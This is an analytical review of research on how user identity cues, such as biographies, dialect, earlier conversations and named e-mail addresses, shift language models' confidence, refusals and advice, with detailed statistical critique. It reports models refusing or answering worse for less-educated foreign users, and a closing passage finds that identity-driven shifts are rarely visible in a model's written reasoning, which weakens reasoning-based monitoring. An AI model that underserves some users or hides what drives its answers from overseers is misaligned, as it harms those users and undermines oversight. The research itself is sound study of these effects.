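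The paper recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence because, it says, this gives a more objective assessment. This does reduce overconfidence, but seems to do so simply by lowering confidence across the board. With stated percentages, attributing the answer to the user lowered confidence by 0.181 and the ECE by 0.179. The models were overconfident under both attributions, so any general drop in confidence would improve the ECE by about the size of the drop, and subtracting 18 points from every stated confidence might have worked as well. Estimating $d$ would show whether the change of attribution also helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones.

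This result and the finding that models give extra weight to a user's opinion can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Atwell and colleagues compared the user with a third party, while this experiment compared the user with the model itself.

Xu and colleagues found another case in which confidence moved and accuracy mostly did not. They told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to play an expert, a layperson or a person of a given race, gender and age. They then asked how many of ten questions the model could answer correctly, and separately had it answer them. All three models predicted higher scores as experts and lower scores as laypeople, while their actual scores stayed about the same. Llama 3 and Claude 3 were also more underconfident as women than as men, and GPT-4o showed little difference. (On race the paper is inconsistent. Its introduction describes the Asian persona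 as more confident than the others, but its results show Llama 3 as especially underconfident in that role.)

These personas describe the model's role, not the user. A model playing a layperson should arguably report low confidence. If so, the flaw is that its answers remain as accurate as they were without the persona.

### Biographies of the user

An earlier experiment did vary the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography before each question and recorded whether the answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. In one version, the biographies differed only in education and country, with the same hobbies and similar language. These are the percentages of correct answers:

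| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
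| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Low education lowered Claude's score on the science questions by 2.4 points for the American user and 25.5 points for the Iranian user. GPT-4 showed no similar pattern. A prompt with no biography is a poor control, because adding even a highly educated American's biography lowered Llama 3's science score by 21 points. Llama 3's TruthfulQA score was highest for the less educated Iranian.

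Refusals also lower a model's score, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model answered incorrectly. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It declined to tell a Russian villager which bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but answered the same question correctly without the biography.

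Some answers suggest that Claude misunderstood the setup and took the biography as a character to play. When the same villager asked about investing and inflation, it replied in broken English: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The mistake is understandable, since the prompt didn't explain how the biography and the question were related, but it means that the experiment partly measures role-play. Each type of user also had only one or two biographies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the trait from that of the particular text.

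All three models are now old, and the researchers didn't measure confidence. If Claude had reported lower confidence along with its worse answers, users would at least have had a warning.

### Stating an identity or writing in a dialect

Real users rarely state their background, but the way they write may reveal it. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two kinds of cue in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In three conditions, the user claimed to be a White, Black or Singaporean male sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singapore English.

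The three biographies give the cleanest comparison because they differ by only one word. Changing "White" to "Black" raised Gemma's estimated refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points, while Qwen never refused. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals (1,705 of 1,743) were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. That is a fairly reasonable response to half a sentence, but the stated race shouldn't affect how often it happens.

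Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that switches off a model's caution, but the large drop in evasions in their counts comes from leaving out the user's biography. Gemma evaded the task 630 times for the user who claimed to be Black, 116 times for the instruction in African American English and 95 times for standard English without a biography. African American English therefore led to slightly more evasions than standard English, and only Singapore English, with 16, led to clearly fewer. The researchers also tested each dialect with only one instruction, which they wrote with a model's help, and a different sentence might have given a different result.

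These tasks have no answer key. The study compares the responses with the original Wikipedia text, but similarity to a source doesn't measure accuracy, and the differences were around 0.01 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The comparison therefore can't be used as an outcome test.

### Calibration in every group

What these studies should be checking is multicalibration, or calibration within every group on a chosen list:

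$$E[Y - p \mid p = v,\; g = 1] = 0 \quad \text{for every level } v \text{ and group } g.$$

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) adapted multicalibration to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They also describe a weaker condition, in which errors average to zero within each group but not necessarily at each level of confidence.

The standard method for multicalibration corrects one group and one stated probability level at a time. A program finds the combination that contributes most to the error, replaces the stated probability with the observed share of correct answers, and repeats. In the earlier table of 400 answers, it would change Anna's 100 answers at 70% to 60% and Ben's 100 answers at 70% to 80%. Each correction lowers the Brier score by a quarter of $0.10^2$, or 0.0025. Afterwards both groups get 60% on the harder claims and 80% on the easier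 ones, so the name no longer affects the stated probability.

In practice the requirement has a tolerance, which is looser for small groups. Detommaso and colleagues allow an average squared calibration error of up to $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the data. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the typical error can be up to about 4 points for a group that makes up half of the users, and up to about 32 points for a group that makes up 1%. The tolerance is looser because small groups provide little data, but this means the guarantee is weakest for the minorities that an audit of identity cues is often about.

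The choice of groups also matters a lot. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* gives an example from Qwen3 8B's answers about computer security. Among answers with a predicted reliability of 70–80%, 75% were correct, so the predictions seem well calibrated overall. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were correct, compared with 91% of the rest. Adding groups based on reasoning to those based on topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15% on four benchmarks.

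A multicalibrated model can still be less accurate for some groups than for others. A model that is right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for another passes if it reports those figures as its confidence. Correcting the probabilities for a group of users also requires knowing who belongs to it.

One of Detommaso and colleagues' methods is a logistic regression with a separate term for each group, very close to the regression with $cZ$ above, but their groups are kinds of question. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted such a regression to a model's probabilities with the user's identity as the cue. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), which examines how stored information about a user affects emotional reasoning, comes close. It estimates demographic coefficients separately for each model, but its outcome is the model's answer and the regression includes no probability.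 Haq and Saldías use similar regressions for refusals and tone. A researcher could fill the gap by reusing Testoni and Calixto's questions with the added sentence describing the person asking instead of the patient.

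## Advice after real conversations: the user's identity or the topic?

When someone asks a chatbot a question mid-conversation, the model's input also includes everything they wrote earlier. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether this earlier text changes the answers to unrelated questions, and whether the change differs between groups of people.

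The 8,011 real conversations come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,396 paid participants chatted with 21 language models and reported their gender, age, ethnicity and other details. Participants typically had six conversations each. Two could be about anything, two had to involve the participant's values, and two had to be about something controversial.

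Kearney and colleagues added to the end of each conversation a question the participant had never asked, such as whether a two-day headache calls for a visit to the doctor. They paired every conversation with every question, which produced more than 800,000 prompts per model for medicine alone. The models were Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

| Domain | Questions | What the researchers measured | Some reported differences |
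|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 102 | Advice to seek medical attention | More often for most non-White groups than for White users, less often for older users |
| Law | 100 | Answers in the user's favor | More often for women than for men (Llama3) |
| Government benefits | 100 | Telling users they are eligible | Less often for women and non-binary users than for men |
| Politically charged facts | 132 | Answers that fit a liberal worldview | More often for women and Hispanic users, less often for Black and older users |
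| Salary | 100 | Recommended starting salary | Lower for non-White than for White users |

Every group gets the same questions, so the true answers cancel out, as in a paired-prompt test. But the participants wrote their own conversations, so the researchers observed the context instead of assigning it. A gap between the model's answers to women and men therefore shows that their conversations differ in some way that affects the model, but not that the model inferred anyone's gender.

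The study also compares answers between groups without checking whether they are correct. Half of the benefits questions describe someone who is eligible and half someone who isn't. A model that says "not eligible" slightly more often to women will get more of the eligible cases wrong and more of the ineligible cases right. The study could have used the answer key to run an outcome test.

### Sensitivity and bias

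For the yes/no questions, Kearney and colleagues read the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then fitted a mixed model, a regression for data in which some observations belong together, like the six conversations of one person. In simplified form it is

$$\text{logit}\,E[p] = \beta_0 + \beta G + \gamma C + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{chatbot}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of "Yes", and $G$ is 1 for the group of interest and 0 for a reference group, such as men. $C$ stands for the controls, which for gender are age, ethnicity and the type of conversation. The last two terms are random effects, one adjustment for each person and one for each chatbot in the original conversations. The regression assumes that these adjustments come from a bell curve centered on zero.

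The study of economists' politics could include an unrestricted constant for each forecaster because the president's party changed while the forecaster stayed the same. Here each person's identity is the same in all six conversations, so an unrestricted constant for each person would absorb $\beta$ completely.

These regressions give two measures. "Sensitivity" is the share of questions in a domain for which $\beta$ differs from zero at the 5% level. "Bias" is the value of $\beta$ in a single regression on all the questions in the domain. If a model answers "Yes" more often to women on half of the questions and less often on the other half, it can have high sensitivity and zero bias.

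Both models had high sensitivity for Black users compared with White users and for women compared with men, above 50% in some domains. For non-binary users it was around 10–20%. The bias was much less pronounced, with the largest average salary gap just over \$400, or about half a percent of an \$80,000 salary. For gender and ethnicity, the coefficients on the yes/no questions were mostly within 0.1 of zero in log-odds, a difference of at most 2.5 percentage points.

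### What the counts can show

A group with no effect would still have a sensitivity of about 5% by chance, and Kearney and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests, such as Benjamini-Hochberg. The chance rate may be slightly lower because they count a question as unaffected if its regression fails to converge. About five false alarms among 102 medical questions can't explain a sensitivity near 50%.

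However, 5% is only the average, and scores can vary a lot around it by chance because all 102 tests use the same people. If the women in the sample happen to have written conversations that make the model more cautious, that coincidence can affect dozens of questions at once. Suppose the test statistics of any two questions have a correlation of 0.5. A group with no effect would then score above 10% about one time in seven, above 20% about one time in twenty, and above 50% only about one time in 180. So the highest scores are convincing, but those for non-binary users are not. A researcher could measure how often such scores occur by chance by shuffling the identities among the 1,396 people and repeating the analysis many times.

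Sensitivity also depends on the size of the group. For example, a model's answers might shift by the same amount for two groups, one with 2,000 conversations and one with 100, relative to a reference group with 4,000. If the tests for the group of 2,000 have 80% power, those for the group of 100 have about 12%, so the sensitivity scores would be about 80% and 12% even though the model treats both groups alike.

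In large groups, though, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. If the probability of "Yes" has a standard deviation of 10 points between conversations, two groups of 4,000 independent conversations are enough to detect a difference of 0.6 points. This is why more than half of the questions can be "sensitive" even though the average gap is a point or two.

The standard errors in the bias regressions may be too small. Kearney and colleagues left out the adjustment for each person because its estimated variance was often almost zero and it kept the regression from converging. They also describe no adjustment for each conversation, although every conversation appears before about 100 questions. If answers that follow the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the true standard errors for a group difference are about 3.3 times those from a regression that treats the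 answers as independent. Some of the smaller bias results could easily be noise.

For medicine and law, the researchers picked the versions of each question that left each model most uncertain, and answers to those versions are probably the easiest to shift. The two models therefore faced partly different questions, which makes their sensitivities hard to compare.

Two findings are still supported. Earlier conversations change the answers, and the average answer differs between at least some of the larger groups. The direction of the differences is less certain. Across groups, the two models' biases had a correlation of 0.68 in medicine and 0.81 for political facts, but −0.52 in law. The agreement in medicine and political facts is weaker support than it looks, because both models read the same conversations and could be reacting to the same chance differences in what each group's members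 wrote.

### Group gaps of a point or two

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeats the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, using 50 questions from each domain. It also adds a second source of conversations, the Community Alignment Dataset, which has 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States.

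They averaged the answers to the 50 questions after each conversation and tested whether the averages differed between groups. Of 240 tests, 136 were significant at the 1% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. But 136 is probably too high, because the tests treat conversations as independent and the average person in the second dataset wrote 22 of them.

The significant gaps were small. The gap between the two most distant groups in a category averaged 0.66 percentage points in law and 2.22 points for benefits, with the other yes/no domains in between. The largest was 4.86 points. Salary gaps averaged \$342 and reached \$883 at most. A typical gap must be smaller, because these figures cover only significant gaps between the most distant groups. But individual conversations could differ by up to 50 points or \$20,000.

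The two studies seem to contradict each other, possibly because Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded answers instead of probabilities. A shift from 49% to 51% changes the answer from "No" to "Yes", but a shift from 80% to 90% leaves it at "Yes". Recording answers can therefore shrink or enlarge the average gap. If a model's probabilities are mostly near 0% or 100%, most of a small shift disappears. If they cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a one-point shift in probability becomes a four-point gap in answers.

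The new models may also have been more certain of their answers in medicine and law, because other models had been used to select for uncertainty. Those two domains did have the fewest significant differences.

But neither explanation is needed for salaries, where both teams recorded a single number with the randomness turned off and their results agree well. One study found just over \$400 at most, and the other found \$342 on average. For the yes/no questions, 2.5 points or less is also close to what Neplenbroek and colleagues found. The main difference is that one team emphasized how often it detected a gap and the other emphasized how large the gap was.

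The direction of the age effect can still differ between models. Older people got lower salary recommendations in the first study, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues report slightly lower ones for younger people.

### Topic as a predictor

People from different groups talk about different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages in PRISM into 22 topics and estimated how a person's identity affects the chance of raising each one. After they controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people talked more about elections and travel. The only control for this in the study by Kearney and colleagues is the broad type of conversation.

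Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore tried to predict the average answer after each conversation from its topic, the person's identity and many features of the text, including emotions, politeness, readability and length. With hundreds of features, an ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise. They mainly used the elastic net, which chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2.$$

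The first term is the usual squared error, where $y_i$ is the average answer after conversation $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction. The other two terms penalize large coefficients, and the $\lambda_1$ term can set a coefficient to exactly zero. The researchers chose the size of the penalties by checking the predictions on held-out conversations.

Topics had the largest coefficient in all 15 combinations of model and domain in the second dataset, and in 12 of 15 in PRISM. Conversations about luxury travel led models to recommend higher salaries, and conversations about budgets or job searches led them to recommend lower ones. People who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

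The size of the coefficients is misleading, though. The topic coefficients evidently compare conversations on a topic with the rest, which makes them look large beside coefficients for one standard deviation of readability. Neplenbroek and colleagues say they standardized all features, so that each coefficient gives the effect of one standard deviation, but this can't be true of the topics. No topic in the second dataset has more than 233 conversations, so the standard deviation of its yes/no indicator is at most about 0.1. The largest benefits coefficient, 18.8 points, would then mean that a topic changes the share of "Yes" answers by more than 170 points, which is impossible.

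There is better evidence that topic matters. In about three quarters of the conversations in the second dataset, the participant received one of 560 preset opening messages, assigned at random, so differences in advice between these topics can't come from the kind of person who chooses them. The elastic net explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations on this dataset, and topics were the strongest predictors.

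A direct comparison in PRISM gives a more modest picture. These are the average differences between Gemma's salary recommendations to two people:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | \$1,483 | \$1,508 |
| Different topics | \$1,677 | \$1,681 |

Changing the topic within a group adds \$194 to the average difference between recommendations, while changing the group within a topic adds only \$25. But this measure understates small gaps, because most of the \$1,483 comes from other differences between conversations, which sometimes add to a group gap and sometimes offset it. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, the \$25 corresponds to a gap of about \$340 between two groups, and the \$194 to a typical gap of about \$980 between topics. Topic is then about three times as important as group, not eight times. Topic still accounts for only about a fifth of the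 variation, so most of the difference between two people's recommendations in PRISM comes from something other than topic or group.

### Does topic explain the group gaps?

A strong predictor of individual answers can explain very little of the gap between groups. A topic contributes to that gap only if one group raises it more often. Suppose talking about job searches lowers the recommended salary by \$1,500, and 8% of younger people's conversations are about job searches, compared with 4% of older people's. The topic then adds $0.04 \times 1500$, or \$60, to the gap.

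Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted the elastic net with and without the topic features to estimate how much of the difference between groups is due to topic. Adding topic reduced the influence of the identity features by 15% on average. In PRISM, where people chose their own topics, the average reduction was about 9%. We would expect a larger reduction if topic were the main reason groups get different advice. Topic's true share may be larger than these figures suggest, because the word counts in both regressions already capture some of the topic, and 22 topics describe 8,011 conversations only coarsely.

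The other dataset raises further doubts about this calculation. Most of its opening messages were random, so topic should be nearly unrelated to identity, and adding topic to the regression should hardly change the identity coefficients. But they fell by 21% on average, more than in PRISM. Adding hundreds of topics to a penalized regression probably changes the other coefficients even when the topics are unrelated to identity.

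Significant group differences were also about as common when topics were mostly random (57% of tests) as when participants chose them (56%). Either the groups differ in something besides their choice of topic, such as how they write or what they say later in the conversation, or a few talkative participants account for many of these results. A cleaner test would compare people from different groups who received the same preset opening message, with standard errors clustered by person.

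Whether to control for topic depends on the research question. If the question is whether the model reacts to signs of gender, topic is a confounder, because women and men talk about different things and the model may respond to each topic the same way whoever raises it. Controlling for topic would be a mistake if the question is whether women and men get different advice, since the difference in topics is part of the effect being measured.

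### Can the model tell who is writing?

To react to identity itself, models would presumably have to recognize it. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics of people from their PRISM conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and whether English was the person's native language. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of Llama and Gemma usually did only slightly better than guessing.

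A user's identity could have a small effect on a model's answers even if the model guesses it poorly. Suppose a model would change an answer by 10 points if it knew the user was a woman, and its internal estimate of the probability that the user is a woman is five percentage points higher for women than for men. Its answers to women and men would then differ by half a point, which is close to the size of the real gaps, even though its guesses about individuals would be nearly worthless.

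Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared earlier conversations with other signs of identity. They expanded the medical, legal and salary questions into 14,440 prompts and combined them with first names, African American English, earlier conversations, or a stored note such as "User is a Black male". They also asked the models to guess the user's race. This is how often each model guessed "Black" when the cue pointed to a Black user:

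| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored note | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

OLMo2 never predicted "Black" from dialect, but compared with standard English, dialect still lowered the salary it recommended by 8% and raised the share of its answers that advised seeking care by 7.5%. The wording of a question can evidently change a model's answers substantially even when the model doesn't identify the user's race.

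### Cues that disagree

Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue. The changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users under the same cue, but an average of only 0.66 between different cues for the same racial group. The effect of adding a note or a conversation therefore depends mostly on the kind of text and very little on the group, so a prompt without any cue is a poor control here too.

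Which group is favored also depends on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, at least one cue favored Black users while another favored White users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of women and men. A study with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Some of these mismatches are mild, because "no difference" counts as a separate conclusion. All the Black-to-White ratios were between 0.92 and 1.08.

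For earlier conversations, the disagreement may be partly due to chance. Each dataset supplied only 100 conversations by Black users and 100 by White users, and the researchers reused them for every question. If recommended salaries vary between conversations as much as Gemma's did in PRISM, chance alone can easily produce a \$400 difference between two samples of this size, as much as the largest gap that Kearney and colleagues found. Reusing the same conversations in a million prompts doesn't reduce this error, and confidence intervals that ignore it would make chance differences look like real reversals.

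Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar pattern with six cues and seven models. They tested for group differences in 24 combinations, each pairing a task with gender, age or ethnicity. Names in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) produced significant differences in one combination, real conversations in nine, and users' statements about themselves in 20. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced exactly the same differences as real conversations. The result for real conversations is fragile, however, because only five conversations represented each group.

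A model may reasonably treat "I am 60" as a request for tailored advice, so the strong effect of explicit statements doesn't necessarily reveal a bias that would affect users who never mention their age. The weak effect of names also doesn't show that effects are weak in real conversations. In both studies, the cue that is easiest to manipulate was a poor substitute for the one that users actually provide.

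### When topic carries the difference

The best argument for Kearney and colleagues' concern is that a gap in advice matters whatever its mechanism. If a model tells one group to "see a doctor" one percentage point less often for the same symptoms, then in a million such conversations 10,000 people miss that advice, whether the model picked up on their age or on their choice of topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues accept this and point out that a gap that arises from users' choice of topic still produces real differences in advice and is harder to notice.

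The best argument on their side is that making a model blind to gender would leave most of the variation in its advice in place, including nearly all of the differences of several thousand dollars between individuals. The content of a person's conversation predicts the advice they will get much better than their group does, which predicts very little.

The topic of a conversation can also be irrelevant context. A job search might be relevant to the user's bargaining position, but a conversation about pets is irrelevant to whether a headache needs a doctor. Because the opening messages were random, the effect of topic is the best-supported case of hidden conditioning in these studies, and it can affect members of every group.

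Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, a system prompt telling the model to reflect on biases from the user's characteristics and to be fair to every group. The number of significant group differences fell from 16 to 9 for political questions, but only from 15 to 14 for benefits, and it stayed at 18 for salaries. The average salary gap rose from \$334 to \$336. Since the prompt didn't mention the earlier conversation, it may have warned the model about the wrong thing. An instruction to ignore everything before the question would have been a more direct test.

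## 280 user identities: how named people change a model's confidence

Groups of users get slightly different answers on average, but an e-mail address can identify one person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts a logged-in user's account e-mail address into the prompt. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this changes Claude's answers to questions where the user's identity should not matter. In their main setting, the prompt also contained a folder named after the user and a short memory file with the user's name and employer or job.

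### Four groups and a set of twins

The study has 280 identities in four groups of 70:

| Group | Who they are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Made-up Americans with Gmail addresses | Kyle Joffrion, student |
| Well-known AI people | Real people, 23 of them safety researchers | Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI |
| Unknown AI people | Made-up people with the same employers | Kyle Joffrion, MIRI |
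| Celebrities outside AI | Actors, athletes, musicians and others | Christian Klien, racing driver |

Each unknown AI person is the "twin" of a well-known one. Yudkowsky and his twin both have an address at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, so a difference between them can't come from the employer. The twin also shares a name with a student in the general population, and comparing those two isolates the effect of the employer. The comparison with Yudkowsky isolates the effect of fame less well, because well-known people's names differ from their twins' in other ways too. For example, ten of the well-known people work at Chinese AI organizations, but all the twins have names from the American sample.

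When asked about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61–71% of the famous identities.

Three of the four tasks produce a number. In the first, Claude says what it would do in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who isn't on the list, and then how confident it is that it would act that way. In the second, it estimates its chance of solving a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems, but doesn't try to solve it. In the third, it grades other answers from 1 to 10. The fourth task consists of requests that might be harmful. Claude refused outright at nearly the same rate for every group, though it was more suspicious of some people than of others.

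The model answers the same questions, about 100 per task, once for each identity. A person's shift is their average minus the general population's average. This is a paired-prompt test with 280 contexts instead of two.

### Small averages and a few large shifts

Claude's answers to well-known AI people were 1.4 points less confident about its own behavior and 1.5 points less confident about solving hard problems than its answers to the general population. Its grades were also 0.11 points lower for the well-known AI people. The shifts for their unknown twins were smaller but in the same direction, so the employer seems to explain part of the effect. Fame alone doesn't explain the rest, because celebrities outside AI had a shift of only +0.24 points when Zhong and colleagues repeated the behavior task with Claude's reasoning switched off.

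Some individual shifts were much larger. Confidence about behavior fell by 5.0 points when the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. She and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had the largest shifts across all outcomes together. Safety researchers make up 23 of the 280 identities but account for eight of the ten largest overall shifts, compared with about one expected by chance. The shifts are not evidence about the people themselves, and Zhong and colleagues think they are an accident of training.

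Without Askell, the group average would still be about −1.35. But Zhong and colleagues picked the 70 people by hand and deliberately included many safety researchers, so a random sample of well-known AI people might have a smaller average shift.

The confidence figures for behavior also need careful reading because Zhong and colleagues adjusted them. Claude sometimes gave the probability of the opposite action by mistake, so they replaced every figure below 50% with 100% minus that figure. An answer of 45% therefore counts as 55%. The adjusted figures measure how far Claude was from indecision and don't always match the probability it stated.

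### Lasting differences and sampling noise

Ask a model the same 100 questions for two identical users and the averages will differ a little, because its answers vary at random. To find out how much of the spread between people is real, Zhong and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_j + \mu_g + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the answer to question $j$ for person $i$. The term $\alpha_j$ is the question's own level, $\mu_g$ is the shift of the person's group, $u_i$ is a lasting effect of the person and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. If the lasting effects have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the averages over $n$ questions vary between people in the same group by

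$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Subtracting the noise term leaves $\tau^2$.

In the behavior task, the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which shrinks to 0.45 in an average of 100. The published figures imply that the averages for the general population had a standard deviation of 0.63. The lasting part is therefore $\sqrt{0.63^2 - 0.45^2}$, or 0.44 points. These are the figures for three of the measures, with the addresses that Zhong and colleagues constructed from each well-known person's employer:

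| Measure | Noise in one person's average | Lasting spread, general population | Lasting spread, well-known AI people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence about behavior | 0.45 points | 0.44 points | 1.54 points |
| Chance of solving a problem | 1.20 points | 0.34 points | 1.14 points |
| Grade (out of 10) | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.083 |

Lasting differences in confidence are three times as large among well-known people in AI as among ordinary users, on both measures. But even ordinary users' names and jobs evidently move Claude's confidence about its behavior up or down by about half a point.

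The noise also determines how far to trust an individual result. If the noise is the same in both groups, lasting differences account for about 92% of the variance between well-known people's averages in the behavior task, but only 47% in the solving task. Suppose a well-known person's measured shift on the solving task is −4 points and the group average is −1.5. The best estimate of that person's lasting shift keeps 47% of the distance from the group average, which gives about −2.7 points.

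Each person answered each question only once, so the noise term includes a name's effects on particular questions as well as random variation. If Askell's name lowered confidence on some dilemmas and raised it on others, those differences would count as noise. That is appropriate for predicting her average on new questions, but it could hide real effects on particular ones. Zhong and colleagues therefore checked whether well-known AI people's answers ranked the questions differently. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of 100 questions in the behavior task had a significantly different rank, as did 4 of 99 in the solving task and 28 of 100 in the grading task. So the names mostly move all answers in the same direction, with more exceptions in grading.

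### Testing one person at a time

For claims about individuals, Zhong and colleagues compared each person's average with the distribution for the general population. The usual statistic for this is

$$t = \frac{\bar y_i - \bar y_{\text{gen}}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/70}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the 70 ordinary users' averages. It includes both the noise and the lasting differences between ordinary users, so a significant result means that a person gets unusual treatment, not just that the name has some effect. When the person tested is an ordinary user, the other 69 serve as the comparison. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then corrects for the number of people tested on each task.

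For Askell, $t$ is about −7.9. If there are 300 tests and nobody else stands out, a person's shift must be about 2.5 points to count as a finding in the behavior task and about 5 points in the solving task. The solving task can therefore easily detect a group average of 1.5 points, but it would miss most individual shifts of 3 points.

These tests rely on the ordinary users' averages following a bell curve. Without that assumption, someone more extreme than all 70 of them would have a p-value of about 0.03, which is far too high to survive the correction. The assumption matters little for Askell, but the result is less certain for a person three or four standard deviations from the mean.

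Choosing Askell as the most extreme of 280 people would normally inflate the estimate of her shift. The run without reasoning helps check this because it produced new answers to the same questions. In that run, her shifts were −5.02 points with the constructed address and −4.84 with her published one, almost the same as before. Her result is therefore not due to chance variation in the answers, though all of it comes from one set of 100 dilemmas.

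### Other models, other people and other prompts

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They used 200 questions per task and a simple system prompt that stated who the user was. One grading task quoted the answer, and the other presented it as the model's own earlier message.

| Task | Models with a lower average for Askell | Still significant after correction |
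|---|---|---|
| Confidence about behavior | 22 of 24 | 16 |
| Grading a quoted answer | 21 of 24 | 13 |
| Grading an earlier message | 22 of 24 | 12 |

No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and newer models didn't have consistently larger or smaller shifts. An Anthropic address with an unknown name also affected many models, but less strongly and less consistently.

The agreement between models is impressive, but the comparison has only two ordinary names, Mary Alberti and Alicia Gonzalez. If ordinary names vary as much on other models as they do on Claude Sonnet 5, an ordinary name will typically differ from the average of two others by about half a point. The comparison used the same names for all 24 models, so such a difference could recur across models. Small shifts in this comparison are therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes Askell.

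GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was tested with all 280 identities. Its average shifts on the behavior task were close to Claude's, at −1.39 and −1.64 points with the two kinds of address, but the people with the largest shifts were different. Yudkowsky came first, with an average absolute shift of 3.4 standard deviations over four outcomes, and Askell came 45th. An ordinary user scores about 0.8 on this scale by chance. Angel Diaz, a made-up person with an address at the safety organization Redwood Research, came second at 2.4, but ranked 37th on Claude. Because Diaz is made up, the employer or the combination of name and employer must matter here, unless the result is partly luck.

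The two rankings aren't strictly comparable, because the GLM-5.2 ranking leaves out the solving task, which would have cost too much, and GLM-5.2 ran outside Claude Code. Even so, the 24-model comparison probably understates how much other models react to individuals, because it tests each of them with a person chosen for her effect on Claude.

The choice of tasks has the opposite effect. In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues tried several tasks on a few identities, then scaled up only the tasks where the identity made a detectable difference. They dropped, for instance, a task in which Claude judged whether an AI system had cheated. They suspect that the effect doesn't appear on objective questions that Claude answers almost perfectly. The full run was a new measurement, so choosing tasks from the pilot didn't necessarily inflate its estimates. But it covered only tasks already known to be sensitive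 to identity, so the average effect over everything people ask Claude is probably smaller.

Telling the model in the prompt to be objective narrowed the grading gap but didn't eliminate it. The gap was no longer statistically significant with three of four detailed grading guides written by AI models, but it remained significant with the longest one. A gap may remain even when it isn't significant, particularly on a coarse scale, so these prompt changes need more testing before they can be considered fixes.

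### An influence that the reasoning rarely mentions

Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer. To see whether this would reveal the influence of the user's identity, Zhong and colleagues had another model search the reasoning from 14,066 of Claude's trials, mostly trials with the identities that produced the most extreme shifts. Only 118 (0.84%) mentioned who the user was, and 213 (1.5%) raised the possibility of a test.

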